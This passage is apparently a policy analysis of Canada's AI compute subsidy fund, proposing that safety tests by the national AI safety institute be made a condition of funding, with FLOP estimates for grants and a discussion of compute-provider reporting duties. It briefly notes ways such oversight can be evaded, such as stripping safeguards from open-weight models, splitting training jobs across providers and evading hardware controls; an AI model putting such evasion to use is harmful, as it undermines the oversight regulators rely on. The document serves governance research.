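Canada's fund reimburses small and medium-sized companies for part of their cloud bills. The government announced it in December 2024 with C$300 million and raised it to C$1 billion in November 2026. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees and either revenue or a substantial early investment round. Each project can claim for between C$100,000 and C$5 million of compute.

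The state's share depends on who supplies the compute. The *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the industry ministry that runs the fund, set it at two-thirds for Canadian providers and half for foreign ones. An American cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary counted as Canadian if the computers and data stayed in the country. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the November changes set the refund at 80% for Canadian-owned providers and 50% for all others. On a C$1 million bill, a startup therefore pays C$200,000 after the refund if it uses a Canadian-owned provider and C$500,000 if it doesn't.

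That change is the best evidence that Canada could add a safety condition quickly. The government decided that ownership mattered and changed the terms of a subsidy to create a financial incentive for it. It could do the same for testing, for example by paying 70% as standard and 80% to companies that let the safety institute examine their models.

The payment process would make such a condition easy to enforce. A successful applicant has 30 business days to accept a contribution agreement, and can't renegotiate its proposal. It then pays its cloud provider and claims the money back, up to four times a year. ISED puts a claim on hold if documents are missing, and can refuse payment if a company doesn't report on time. The required documents could include a certificate from the safety institute.

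Contributions come in three kinds. A project with strong benefits to Canada may get money it never has to repay. Another may have to repay the money unless it meets milestones, such as registering intellectual property in Canada. A project with weaker benefits may get what is effectively a loan. Completing a safety test could easily be one of these milestones. But the most promising projects, which may include the most capable models, are the most likely to get non-repayable money, so the agreement would also have to let the state recover that money after a serious breach.

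Every recipient files an annual report on its spending and technical progress. Its financial statements need an outside audit or, at a minimum, the signature of a professional accountant or the company's finance chief. These checks can reveal that a company claimed for GPU-hours it never bought, but they can't reveal whether its product gives dangerous medical advice.

The nearest thing to a safety requirement is in ISED's *Application Guide*, which asks applicants for a risk assessment, ways to reduce the risks and a description of any human review. It also says there will be regular check-ins on whether recipients are complying with their agreements. A company may not have to follow its assessment once it is funded, so the assessment would have more force if the agreement required the promised precautions. Some security and monitoring costs are already eligible, so the fund will help pay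 for precautions that its published guides don't require.

Mycroft, a Toronto company, was awarded C$553,465 in March 2026 for an AI agent platform that automates cybersecurity work. The public record, ISED's *Grants and Contributions* (2026), lists faster innovation, commercialisation and a choice of compute suppliers as the expected results, though the full agreement may contain more. An agent that handles other companies' security is a good candidate for an independent test, because a fault could expose every customer.

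By late November 2026 the fund had committed C$118 million to 89 companies, or about C$1.3 million each on average. Riehl reports that demand had vastly exceeded the original C$300 million. The government is therefore in a strong position to set conditions, but it is slow to make awards. Mycroft's agreement came more than seven months after applications closed, though the ministry aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days. A safety test before the award would add to that wait, so it would be better to require one before the product's release, when there is also a finished model to test.

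### The institute next door

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is in the same ministry as the fund. The government created it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It supports university research and works with the National Research Council, a government laboratory, on 13 projects that include deepfake detection, autonomous agents and methods for testing models. It has also signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, to work together on safety research and testing (ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025)). Neither of the fund's guides gives the institute a role in choosing recipients or testing their models.

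Canada had planned to create a regulator alongside its AI safety institute. The proposed AI and Data Act would have imposed obligations on "high-impact" systems, and the government set aside C$5.1 million for the office of an AI and Data Commissioner, according to Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector*. The bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The institute survived because it didn't depend on the bill, but it was left without a regulator that might have acted on its findings.

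The national AI strategy of June 2026 promises the institute another C$50 million, partly for transparent evaluations of models, and proposes a certificate for trustworthy AI products (DLA Piper, 2026). The government has also proposed a Digital Safety Commission that could issue binding orders and fine companies up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. But the commission described in McLauchlan (2026) is concerned with privacy and social media, and it is not clear that it could demand a test of an unreleased model.

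A funding agreement could fill part of this gap now. The institute couldn't examine all 89 companies in depth on about C$10 million a year, but it wouldn't need to, because their products differ in how much harm they could do. Recent recipients include a surveillance technology company, a virtual healthcare platform and a company that makes AI for regulatory work. Staff could read the risk assessments, ask most recipients for their own test results, and examine the few products that could do serious harm.

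As in South Korea, one ministry would judge companies it had chosen to support. The agreement could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring the institute to publish a summary of each severe finding and the company's response.

### How large a model a grant can train

A grant in GPU-hours converts to FLOP with one multiplication, and the result shows whether it could train a model above the compute thresholds in AI laws. Sarvam's reported grant in India, the largest single award of GPU-hours described so far, came to about 17.9 million H100 hours:

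17.9 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The figure of 10¹⁵ is roughly an H100's peak speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. The 0.4 allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on the same training run for the whole six months.

On those assumptions, the grant passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but reaches only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ used in California and South Korea. The shortfall against 10²⁶ is the more certain result, because even at full peak speed, which no real run achieves, the grant would yield 6.4 × 10²⁵. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, but 40% of that higher peak would still give only 5.2 × 10²⁵.

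The first result depends on how Sarvam used its chips. A single training run would have to use 39% of the chip hours to pass 10²⁵ operations. Developers also spend compute on small experiments, failed runs, data preparation and testing, and Sarvam trained at least two models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of one) in the training data. If Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute proportionally.

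Most awards are far below either threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that every GPU is an H100 and that, for Canada, a GPU-hour costs C$4.

| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP if spent on one run | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest EU Fast Lane award | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Largest Canadian project | 1.25 million | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Largest award in a British open call for Isambard-AI | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
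| Largest standard block in an early GENIAC round | 1.75 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Sarvam's reported grant | 17.9 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 260% |

The small size of most awards is a policy choice. If Canada gave its entire C$1 billion to one company, the money would buy 250 million GPU-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government limits each project to C$5 million.

A funder can set its own compute threshold instead of copying the legal ones. Because it pays by the GPU-hour, it could require a test for any project above, say, one million hours. This rule would be easy to administer but would miss some dangerous projects. A team that starts from a powerful open-weight model benefits from the compute already used to train it, and can remove the model's safeguards with a tiny award. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also warns that dangerous work may need less compute over time.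 The contract should therefore require a test when either the award is large or the purpose is risky.

### Do the conditions reach the right companies?

The companies building the most capable models own or rent huge numbers of chips and have no use for a C$5 million project. Canada's fund excludes them by design. Critics can fairly object that safety conditions would burden a health startup but place no obligations on the developer of the model its product uses.

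The objection holds when subsidies are used as a substitute for law. Governments could address it by attaching conditions to all advanced compute, whoever pays for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting access to the latest chips to companies that join a regulatory scheme. These companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines building such controls into the hardware, and says some users are likely to have a strong incentive to evade them.

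*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects compute as the basis for broad domestic AI governance, arguing that it makes no sense for a country to limit or deny compute to its own economy. It also argues that chips that let officials inspect computations would contain at least a security weakness, and perhaps a surveillance back door, and could push some AI use into an underground market.

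These are serious arguments against monitoring inside chips, but they mostly don't apply to a funding agreement. The state withholds a discount rather than the chips themselves, and it can check compliance through invoices, logs and a test of the finished model. The drawback of this milder approach is that a company can avoid every condition by paying full price.

Governments can reach some of those companies as customers. A frontier developer that ignores subsidies may still want to sell to hospitals, tax offices and armies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a contract template with a clause on auditing a seller's records about its AI system, but the clause is optional, and auditing records isn't a substitute for testing the model. A small country's purchases may also be worth less to the developer than releasing a model early. Procurement works best for checking a product the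 government is about to use, and much less well for models a company keeps in-house.

Safety conditions placed on cloud providers can also cover customers who receive no subsidy. When a state subsidises a provider or guarantees to buy its capacity, it can require the provider to identify large customers, keep records and report very large training jobs. Europe's planned Gigafactories and India's five-year GPU purchase would both give governments a chance to do this. Canada passed up a similar chance in September 2026, when it published a data centre framework in which it asked companies to follow responsible development guidelines but didn't require them to.

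Duties on compute providers also have gaps. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented, but not necessarily what the customer trained. A customer can split a job between providers, though this is awkward for a large run because the chips must exchange data constantly. The richest developers can use their own data centres instead of renting. A reporting duty on subsidised providers would therefore catch mid-sized developers more reliably than the largest ones.

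Testing small recipients' models would also give an institute's staff practice in handling confidential models, agreeing deadlines and writing findings that a company can act on. But testers learn little about a model that can plan a cyberattack by testing one that can't. Britain's institute built its expertise by testing frontier models. Institutes that can't get early access to those models could reasonably start with ones built using subsidised compute.

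The case for starting early is strongest where governments are trying to create national champions. South Korea plans to invest in a frontier model, and Canada backed Cohere's C$7 billion funding round in October 2026, according to *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026). Cohere's known safety agreement with the Canadian institute is a memorandum separate from that funding. A government has the most influence over such a company before paying it, and should ask for access to future models then, because a company that succeeds may never need public money again.
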